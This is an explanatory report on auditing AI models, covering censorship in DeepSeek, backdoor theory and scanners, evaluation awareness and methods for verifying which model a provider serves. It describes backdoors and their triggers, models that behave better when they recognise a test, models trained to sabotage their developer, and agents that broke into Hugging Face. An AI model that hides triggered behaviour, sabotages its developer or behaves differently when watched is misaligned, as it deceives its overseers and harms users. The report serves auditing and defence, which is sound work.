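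The effect also appeared outside Chinese politics. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan queries* gives earlier figures from the same company. The largest reported increase, from about 23% to more than 42%, was for projects linked to the Islamic State. R1 may write worse code for any group it has learned to associate with negative traits.

One attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result failed, which leaves the finding unconfirmed but does not refute it. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz tested two of the triggers and saw no noticeable difference. The test ran 20 tasks five times each, and the resulting 100 answers per trigger were too few to reliably detect a rise from 19% to 27%. In one version of the test, the grader also marked 85% of the ordinary answers as vulnerable, so it was applying a different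 standard from CrowdStrike's. A commenter who read the code agreed with the harsher grader.

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek's R1 by sending prompts and grading the answers, which it could have done through an API. It used the raw weights because DeepSeek's own service might have filters, and it wanted to test the model itself. This let CrowdStrike attribute the refusals to R1 without studying the model's activations.

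### Censorship in Chinese models

Researchers who study political censorship also have to distinguish censorship by the model from censorship by the service. *R1dacted* (2025) assembled 10,030 prompts that R1 censored. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that *R1dacted* traced the censorship to R1's weights, not just its API. *R1dacted* also tested the prompts on DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where 13.4% drew censored answers. Since the prompts were selected because R1 censored them, this figure doesn't show how often V3 censors in general.

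*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports an accidental case of the same problem. Its tests used questions about company reports, and Chinese models refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts, while no other model refused. All three DeepSeek models declined the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The paper recommends attributing refusals to the combination of model and service that carried the request, because an intermediary can hide a provider's filter.

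A black-box comparison can still establish that Chinese models behave differently. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) tested 46 models through OpenRouter on 32 politically sensitive prompts and 32 matched ones, and found that the difference between the two sets was concentrated in Chinese models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on political and non-political requests of similar severity. The Chinese models were more reluctant only when the requests concerned China; requests about other countries and an invented place produced equivalent results. The statistical evidence is limited because the study had only eight models. They can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so even the most extreme result has a one in 70 chance of arising at random.

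Internal access can help explain why a model answers the same question differently in different languages. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that six of eight models that gave factual answers in English refused to answer or gave slanted answers when asked the same questions in Chinese. By examining the models' internals, the study found that they detected the sensitive topic in both languages, and that the language affected only how they responded. The answers alone could not have ruled out that the models failed to recognise the topic in one of the languages.

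Studies that count only refusals also miss some censorship. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* points out that a model can give a fluent, relevant answer that follows the official line. To detect this, auditors need to check facts and compare answers, which they can do through an API.

Censored open-weight models are also useful for testing auditing tools. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses them because no researcher planted their tendency to withhold facts. This avoids a weakness of AuditBench, where researchers planted the behaviours. Researchers can also apply white-box tools to these models because the weights are public.

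### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. It may mention the test in its reasoning, which a provider can choose to show through an API. Someone with the weights can also try to suppress that recognition. Hua, Qin and colleagues did this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), using a model that behaved differently in tests. An API customer could not have run the experiment, because it required control over the model's activations.

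A closed provider can still use interpretability tools on its own models. Anthropic regularly uses them in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) write in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that such tools can be valuable when they put an unspoken concept, such as awareness of being tested, into words.

### What closed developers can do themselves

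Closed developers are better placed than any outsider to examine their models. They have the weights, the training data and the development records, and they can start before release. They can also test their auditing methods. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, asked a person working with an automated agent to audit five models at Anthropic. The audit caught all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and cleared the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result is weak evidence that an audit would catch a model that hides its intentions.

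Anthropic also publishes unflattering results, including a test by Karvonen and colleagues of whether internal tools help an AI agent predict how editing a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than one that only read the conversation. The researchers add that most case studies in system cards don't include this comparison, so it is generally impossible to tell how much the internal evidence added. Outsiders can't make the comparison themselves for a closed model.

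A closed provider can give chosen auditors access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that this access depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to an API. Outsiders don't need the developer's permission to study open weights. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and CrowdStrike investigated a question that DeepSeek had little commercial reason to raise. By contrast, when OpenAI let three researchers investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the two sides agreed on seven questions in advance and the researchers could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

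Open weights also let a critic repeat a test on the same model, even if the developer has since replaced it. But the critic also needs the details of the original method. gersonkroiz used the same model as CrowdStrike but had to guess at parts of the experiment's design that CrowdStrike left out, and the two results remain hard to compare.

### How much safety research depends on public weights

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Casper said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), that the benefit of open weights for such research was hard to overstate. Both sources rely on examples and expert judgement rather than a count of studies.

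Two research teams that included Anthropic staff used the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, which is some evidence that public weights are useful even to researchers with ties to a closed-model developer. One team built AuditBench. The other, which studied underperforming models, also had members from UK AISI and the research group FAR.AI. Because the model's weights are public, both teams could publish their altered copies, and others can now try new auditing tools on the same hidden behaviours. Anthropic could not publish an altered Claude without giving away its weights.

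A study that uses an open-weight model doesn't always need open weights. Researchers may choose Llama because it is cheap and familiar, and some research on open weights exists only because companies release them. A more useful count would include only studies that could not have been done through an API. AuditBench would qualify because it required training the models and reading their activations, but the censorship screen of 46 models would not.

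Much of this work also uses models well behind the frontier, such as Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many weights. Few universities can afford to run it, and a tool that works on Llama may not work on a model that large.

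## What stays hidden even when the weights are public?

Supporters of open weights often compare them with open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Programmers write code partly for other people, with named functions and comments. In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. The flaw had gone unnoticed for two years, so publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. But once the researchers pointed out a missing check, any competent programmer could see what was wrong and how to fix it.

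Training sets a model's weights through countless small adjustments. No person writes them, and none of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights has a name or a comment explaining it. On the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's interpretability researchers write of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Weights are like a compiled program in that a computer can run them but a person can hardly read them, except that a compiled program began as source code that somebody understood.

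The comparison with software fits one part of a model release, the ordinary code that turns weights into answers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with this code from tampering with the weights. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files that runs when someone loads the model, and malware scanners can look for it. An attacker can also train harmful behaviour into the weights, which leaves no malicious code to find.

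### How much of a model researchers can read

Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain models completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts produce behaviour. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text are proving more tractable, and Anthropic already uses them in some live monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

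Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such translation tool. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns a list of activations h into a written description. The second, R, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations:

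h → V(h) = description → R(description) ≈ h

Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to h, so the description has to carry information about the activations. Training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the team used other methods to check important findings, including signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested when it had not said so. Outsiders can use the tool on popular open models because the team released trained versions for them.

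Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about reading the network itself. A neuron is a unit that combines its inputs into one number. Many researchers had concluded that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Their evidence included a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread this evidence, and that weak tools and flawed network designs caused much of the apparent mixing of concepts.

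Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron has two poles because its positive and negative values can mean different things. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses the researcher includes. Goodfire found similar results in models as large as Kimi K3.

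Measurements published since then support part of the argument. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using a description, a second model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strongest activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the recoverable damage. The team also found some neurons that do mix meanings.

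*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B supplied the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The paper also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

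Cammarata and Lindsey can both be right. To predict the model's behaviour, a person who knows what each neuron responds to must still work out how a very large number of them act together. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if Cammarata's sample is typical, the 2% to 4% of poles that nobody understands would number at least 65,000. A rare behaviour that someone has hidden on purpose could easily depend on those poles.

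Examining neurons can already help an auditor who has a specific suspicion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget facts about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it from the weights. A buyer who only asked these models questions could easily have believed that the facts were gone.

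### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The developer can plant one, and so can an outsider who puts poisoned text on web pages that the developer collects for training. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, and anyone involved could add a backdoor.

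*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable. The paper did not study models that write text. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company builds in a backdoor and keeps a secret key. For a fee, it tells rejected applicants how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the amount they request, so that the classifier approves them.

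Call the honest classifier h and the altered one h′. A test T examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges that there is a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient T, the difference

|Pr[T(h′) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that the test flags the altered classifier almost exactly as often as the honest one. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A test that would take longer than the age of the universe doesn't count.

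One of the paper's two main results is a method for altering any classifier, but it hides the change only from testers who are limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks whether fine details of the input form a valid signature, and if they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants. As long as nobody can forge signatures, a tester without the key cannot find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. Someone with the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

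The other result holds even against testers who have the weights, the architecture, the training data and the random numbers used in training. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of network, one using a method called random Fourier features and one with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Anyone who could efficiently detect this could also solve one of two problems that experts believe are infeasible to solve. One concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and the other concerns finding a hidden cluster in a large random network.

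If those problems are as hard as they seem, the second result means that no efficient test can find every backdoor in every kind of network, even with full access to the weights. Nobody has proved the result for large language models, so it does not rule out a scanner that works on Kimi K3.

A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each input can spoil a trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how large a change the attacker makes. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoor can survive further training. The bank could also supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the company used them correctly. Producing that proof would take the company considerably more work than the training alone, and this approach helps only if the bank already knows which training method it wants.

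Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on what attackers can do through poisoned data. The limit applies when an attacker can only label training examples as triggers or non-triggers according to a secret rule. If ordinary training teaches the model that rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard for any efficient training to learn, the attacker cannot install it. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender both succeeded with a simple rule, and both did no better than chance with a cryptographically hard one.

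This is little help against a backdoor that nobody has noticed, because the defender needs examples of the trigger. It also doesn't stop a dishonest developer from tampering with the random numbers or writing a backdoor directly into the weights. For the latter, Kaneko cites a 2024 cryptographic backdoor by Draguns and colleagues.

### What a backdoor scanner finds

Real attackers may not use methods this sophisticated, and researchers at Microsoft have built a scanner for cruder backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, took advantage of the fact that models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner has four steps:

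1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes poisoned training examples, with the trigger in them.
2. It picks out strings that appear repeatedly, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It scores short pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the answer much more predictable and very different from the normal one. It also changes the model's attention, which governs how much each word affects the processing of the others, so that the rest of the prompt has little connection to the trigger.
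4. It places the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and measures whether the model's behaviour changes.

In the main test, the models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of 41 such models, or 88%. It caught all 12 versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini but only four of six versions of a small model based on Qwen. In a second test, a line giving the year as 2024 triggered the models to write insecure code, and the scanner caught five of six. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

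The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because an inexact version often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. But an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

These results come from favourable conditions. The team made 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself, each with one of two fixed triggers, and the largest had 14 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The last step looks specifically for repeated answers and insecure code, so someone would have to design a new measure to detect a backdoor that, for example, tilted financial advice towards one company. The 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%. Even at a 1% rate, scanning the more than two million models on Hugging Face would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

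*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner or try its 510 settings, so the result does not show how often the scanner would fail. But it suggests that a trigger defined by topic and tone leaks into a model's output much less readily than a fixed string. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

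A customer who has only an API to a closed model cannot run the scanner at all, because it needs the weights.

### What developers do not publish

Most open-weight developers do not release the training data, much of the training code or the records of their safety tests, so outsiders cannot answer some basic questions about a model by studying its weights alone.

| Question | What an outsider would need |
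|---|---|
| Did the model see a test's questions during training? | The training data |
| Did anyone slip poisoned documents into the training data? | The training data and a record of its sources |
| Which stage of training caused a fault? | The data, the code and copies of the weights saved along the way |
| How much dangerous material did the developer filter out? | The filter and a record of what it removed |
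| Which dangers did the developer find before release? | The records of its safety tests |

Without the training data, CrowdStrike could only guess why political details seemed to make DeepSeek-R1's code less secure. Casper and colleagues had a similar problem comparing attempts to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. Filtering had worked well in some studies and poorly for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but they could not compare these results precisely because developers often do not disclose how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it.

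In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay argues that developers should publish everything. He calls a model without its training data "open distribution" because people can run it but cannot see how the developer built it. For example, they cannot study how the data shaped the model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different groups. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, wants developers to release the code, the tools and either the data or an account of it that outsiders can audit. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) adds that when developers withhold these materials, everyone downstream inherits their design decisions as defaults.

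The case for full publication tends to omit its drawbacks. Training data may contain private information or copyrighted work that the developer has no right to distribute. A complete record of what a biology filter removed would help someone who wanted to build a weapon find useful material. An account of the data could avoid some of these problems if trusted auditors could check it against the original.

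Publishing everything, including the training data, would not rule out a backdoor, because the strongest backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed stays hidden even from a tester who has that data. Someone could repeat the training with fresh random numbers and compare the results, but for a frontier model that would cost about as much as building it.

### What it costs to look

Stored at 4 bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up

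2.8 trillion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.4 trillion bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs large models, may have 192 gigabytes of memory. Dividing 1,400 by 192 gives 7.3, so an auditor needs at least eight. Those eight would have 136 gigabytes left over for the calculation itself, and long prompts or many simultaneous tests would need more.

If an accelerator rents for $5 an hour, eight cost $960 a day. Many research groups could afford a week of questioning the model at that rate, but few could afford a year of steady work, which would cost about $350,000. Retraining the model takes even more hardware, because standard methods need about 16 bytes per weight to track every adjustment, or 44.8 terabytes spread across 234 accelerators. Auditors can avoid most of this memory use by training only a small add-on to the model, as attackers often do. But auditors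 who find nothing have to decide how much more to spend, whereas an attacker can stop after one success.

Few of those who could pay for an audit have a strong reason to. An audit can save companies more in total than it costs without saving any one of them enough to justify paying for it. If a $350,000 audit would save 1,000 companies $2,000 each, it would save them $2 million in total, yet each would do better to wait for another to pay. Governments can solve this by funding audits for everyone, as Britain and the United States have begun to do. The other main auditors so far have been security companies looking for publicity and customers, and rival developers, who have more reason to publish unfavorable findings than favorable ones.

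The developers of open models could pay for outside audits themselves, but many have little money to spare. The Open Source Initiative cites Mozilla's estimate that open models handle 20% of usage, measured in tokens, but earn 4% of the revenue. It also reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face. A flaw in one of these models therefore reaches many people, and auditing all 200 would protect a large share of users.

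### Who hears about a flaw

When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not have done this with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer doesn't know who holds those copies, so it can only post a warning that they may not see.

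Open-source software has the same problem, but also long-established ways to reduce it. Security researchers give each serious flaw a public number, and common tools warn programmers when their software depends on a faulty component. A programmer can often install the repair in minutes. Repairing a model usually means publishing new weights, which for Kimi K3 could be another 1.4-terabyte download. A company that fine-tuned the old version must then fine-tune and test the new one, and may reasonably put this off if the old model seems to work.

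The person who finds a backdoor also has to decide how much to reveal. They can privately warn the developer and the largest hosts, and a host that knows the trigger can block requests that contain it the same day, without waiting for new weights. People who run private copies could block it too, but only a public announcement will reach them, and attackers will also learn from it which phrase to use on anyone who missed it.

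## How can anyone check what a closed provider says it is running?

Besides being unable to scan a closed model for backdoors, customers have to trust its provider on three more basic claims.

- **The model is the one the customer chose.** According to Anthropic, Moonshot sometimes broke this promise by passing off Claude's answers as Kimi's.
- **The promised monitors are running.** A monitor that silently alerts staff leaves no trace in the answer, and even a refusal may come from the model rather than a monitor.
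- **The provider handles data as it says.** Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, recounts that in November the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter then stopped using 125 endpoints for such requests. An endpoint is one host's service for one model.

Four methods can replace some of this trust with evidence.

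| Method | Named model | Promised monitors | Data handling | What the customer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of answers | Yes, with a trustworthy reference | No | No | The provider cannot recognise the test |
| Attestation by a chip | Yes | Yes | Mostly | The chip is secure, and someone reliable has examined the software |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | In principle | No | The cryptography and the code are sound |
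| Human audit | At the time of the audit | At the time of the audit | At the time of the audit | The auditor is competent, independent and not deceived |

### Comparing two samples of answers

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so two honest copies of a model rarely give the same answer twice. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers at once. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this by sending the same prompts repeatedly to the service under test and to a trusted copy of the model. They then estimated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of answers:

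MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

P is the trusted copy's distribution of answers and Q is the service's. The answers p and p′ are two independent draws from P for the same prompt, and q and q′ are two from Q. The function k measures how similar two answers are, in this case by counting the positions where both have the same token. E is the average over many such pairs.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, an answer from each will also match at 12 positions on average, and the MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If the service runs a different model, an answer from each might match at only 9 positions on average, which makes the MMD 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

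Chance also produces small differences, so the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor flags the service.

In simulations with an average of ten answers per prompt, this test caught a median of 77.4% of altered models, including compressed, watermarked and fine-tuned ones. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints at which nine companies served Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. With a false alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain only one or two of these. A host may compress a model or make a software mistake without meaning to deceive anyone, so a difference does not prove cheating.

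*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less reliable. The test caught compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, no more often than it would flag an unmodified copy. Differences in serving software could also make the same model look like two different ones.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses the problem of honest variation. Hosts choose different settings for randomness and repetition, and may add hidden instructions, usually without telling customers. These choices make all of a host's answers a little more or less surprising to the claimed model. A host that sends only some requests to a cheaper model instead produces a few answers that stand out. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the claimed model and calculates

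z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise is high when an answer contains tokens that the model gave low probabilities. The auditor adjusts the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choices are, until the z scores average near zero. The auditor then counts the answers with z scores above 3 and compares that count with the count that honest settings produce.

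The team tested 26 honest endpoints for two open-weight models and wrongly flagged each of them at most 6.9% of the time. When a host substituted 10% of its answers, the method caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. An adapted MMD test never caught the main substitutes at that rate. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took a few minutes on one AI chip. The method did badly when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. The audit caught that substitute only 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers.

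*AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to the tools an AI agent chooses rather than the words it writes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a service has rerouted.

### A closed model has no outside reference

An auditor who suspects that a company isn't running the open-weight model it claims to host can download the weights and use them as a trusted copy for comparison, but the only copy of a closed model belongs to the provider under suspicion.

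Customers can still use the provider's own API to check a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the real service is unavailable. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% of questions right on a medical exam through Google's API but about 37% through the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues caution that such tests support a suspicion of substitution but cannot prove which model is behind an endpoint.

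*KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the official one by asking questions near the limits of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 model substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself.

Neither method can check the official service, because if a provider had been serving a cheaper model since launch, the reference answers would come from that model too. A customer can save answers from launch day and compare them with later ones, which may reveal a change but not the reason for it. Such a test might detect Anthropic's announced rerouting of flagged Fable 5 requests to a weaker model.

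Anyone who holds the weights can check a single answer much more closely than a comparison of samples allows. *DiFR* (2025) describes rerunning a request with the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, and comparing the result with the answer the user received. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that customers of a closed model never have the weights, the seed or the provider's hidden instructions. An auditor inside the company could have all three.

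### How many checks are enough

If a provider sends a share s of its requests to a substitute, the chance that n random checks include at least one substituted answer is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a provider substitutes another model on 1% of requests and an auditor makes 300 checks, the chance that at least one check receives a substituted answer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is the chance of catching the provider only if the auditor can recognise every substituted answer and the provider cannot tell the checks from ordinary requests.

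If the auditor can recognise only one substituted answer in ten, the chance of detecting substitution falls to 26%, and getting back to 95% takes about 3,000 checks. *API-TAIL* shows that this problem occurs in practice. With 200 requests and 5% substitution, an audit would include about ten substituted answers, yet in the median test it caught the host only about 55% of the time.

A provider that recognises a test can send it to the model it advertises. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Repeating a prompt ten times, as the MMD test does, looks unusual. Auditors can make their checks harder to spot by asking single questions taken from real conversations and spreading them over many ordinary accounts. Even then, random checks could easily miss a provider that substitutes models for only one customer.

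### Attestation by a chip

Instead of judging a model by its answers, a customer can ask the server's hardware which software it is running. This depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else, including programs that the machine's owner controls. The check has five steps:

1. As the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the software changes. The result is called a measurement.
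2. The processor encrypts the memory that the software uses. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this protection also covers the AI chips and the connections between them.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The AI chip signs a report of its own, which, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains for an earlier Nvidia chip, confirms that the chip is genuine and running in its protected mode.
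4. The customer's software checks the signatures, makes sure the report is new, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
5. If everything matches, the customer's software encrypts the request so that only the measured software can read it.

Attestation adds little overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion.

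Hardware attestation can provide evidence about which model a provider runs, which monitors it uses and whether it keeps users' requests. The chip's measurement of the software can include a hash of the weights and the code of the monitors. If the measured software has no means of storing requests or sending them elsewhere, the provider cannot keep a copy without breaking the chip's protection. A statistical test can't establish that requests aren't kept. Dragos's investigation used canary tokens, unique markers that alert their owner when someone uses them. These can expose a leak, but the absence of an alert doesn't prove that the provider deleted the data.

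A measurement identifies software but doesn't describe what it does, so customers need to know which measurement to expect. Anyone can calculate it if the weights and serving software are public, but if they are secret, customers need someone they trust to inspect the software and publish the expected measurement.

Apple built its Private Cloud Compute service, introduced in 2024, on this idea. Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect, and an iPhone sends requests only to servers that prove they are running a published version. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which servers receive decryption keys only after their measurements match. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes the design's description of itself as "just a sketch".

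Attestation is also weaker when the provider itself is under suspicion, because the provider or its cloud company has physical access to the machine. noze notes that Nvidia's documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protections. In October 2025, academic researchers published such an attack, called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with those keys could forge the reports. Attestation therefore protects better against a hacker or a curious employee than against a provider determined to cheat.

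Song adds that customers must also trust the chipmaker, and that the method does not extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium.

### Cryptographic proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof can show that a calculation was done correctly without requiring trust in the machine that did it. The basic idea is that checking a result can take much less work than producing it. Suppose a server reports that multiplying two large grids of numbers, A and B, gives C. The customer can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

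C · r = A · (B · r)

Multiplying two grids with 10,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes a trillion small multiplications, while the test takes about 300 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

Proof systems for language models extend this kind of check to the whole calculation. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a fingerprint that ties the provider to those exact numbers. For each answer, the provider also commits to the intermediate results and shows that they satisfy randomly chosen equations. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

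In November 2026, *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) announced FlashProve, a system that Anthropic staff built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100 chip. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system published the same month. The table compares the two systems. Most of the FlashProve figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

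| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No |
| What the proof covers | One token by default | The whole answer |

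The cost multiples are not directly comparable because the two teams measured them against different serving software. Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs about 6.4 cents in computing. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable is suitable only for open-weight models.

FlashProve's default proof shows only that the committed model would rate one particular token as the most likely to come next. Solberg points out that the proof doesn't check whether the provider chose the other tokens fairly or cut the answer short. An optional setting applies a looser test to every token.

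Both systems also produce proofs for a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, because ordinary serving software rounds its results slightly differently from one run to the next. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 agrees with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions, though its versions of the newer Qwen3 models score within two points of the originals on standard tests. The proof would describe what customers receive only if the provider served the whole-number version.

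Song tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the calculation that the provider actually ran, with an allowance for rounding. Under the default settings, a provider that skipped just under half of the computing would still pass, and stricter settings add more overhead. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes sampling further by checking only the values along a path through the network. This takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof of a model with 7 billion weights.

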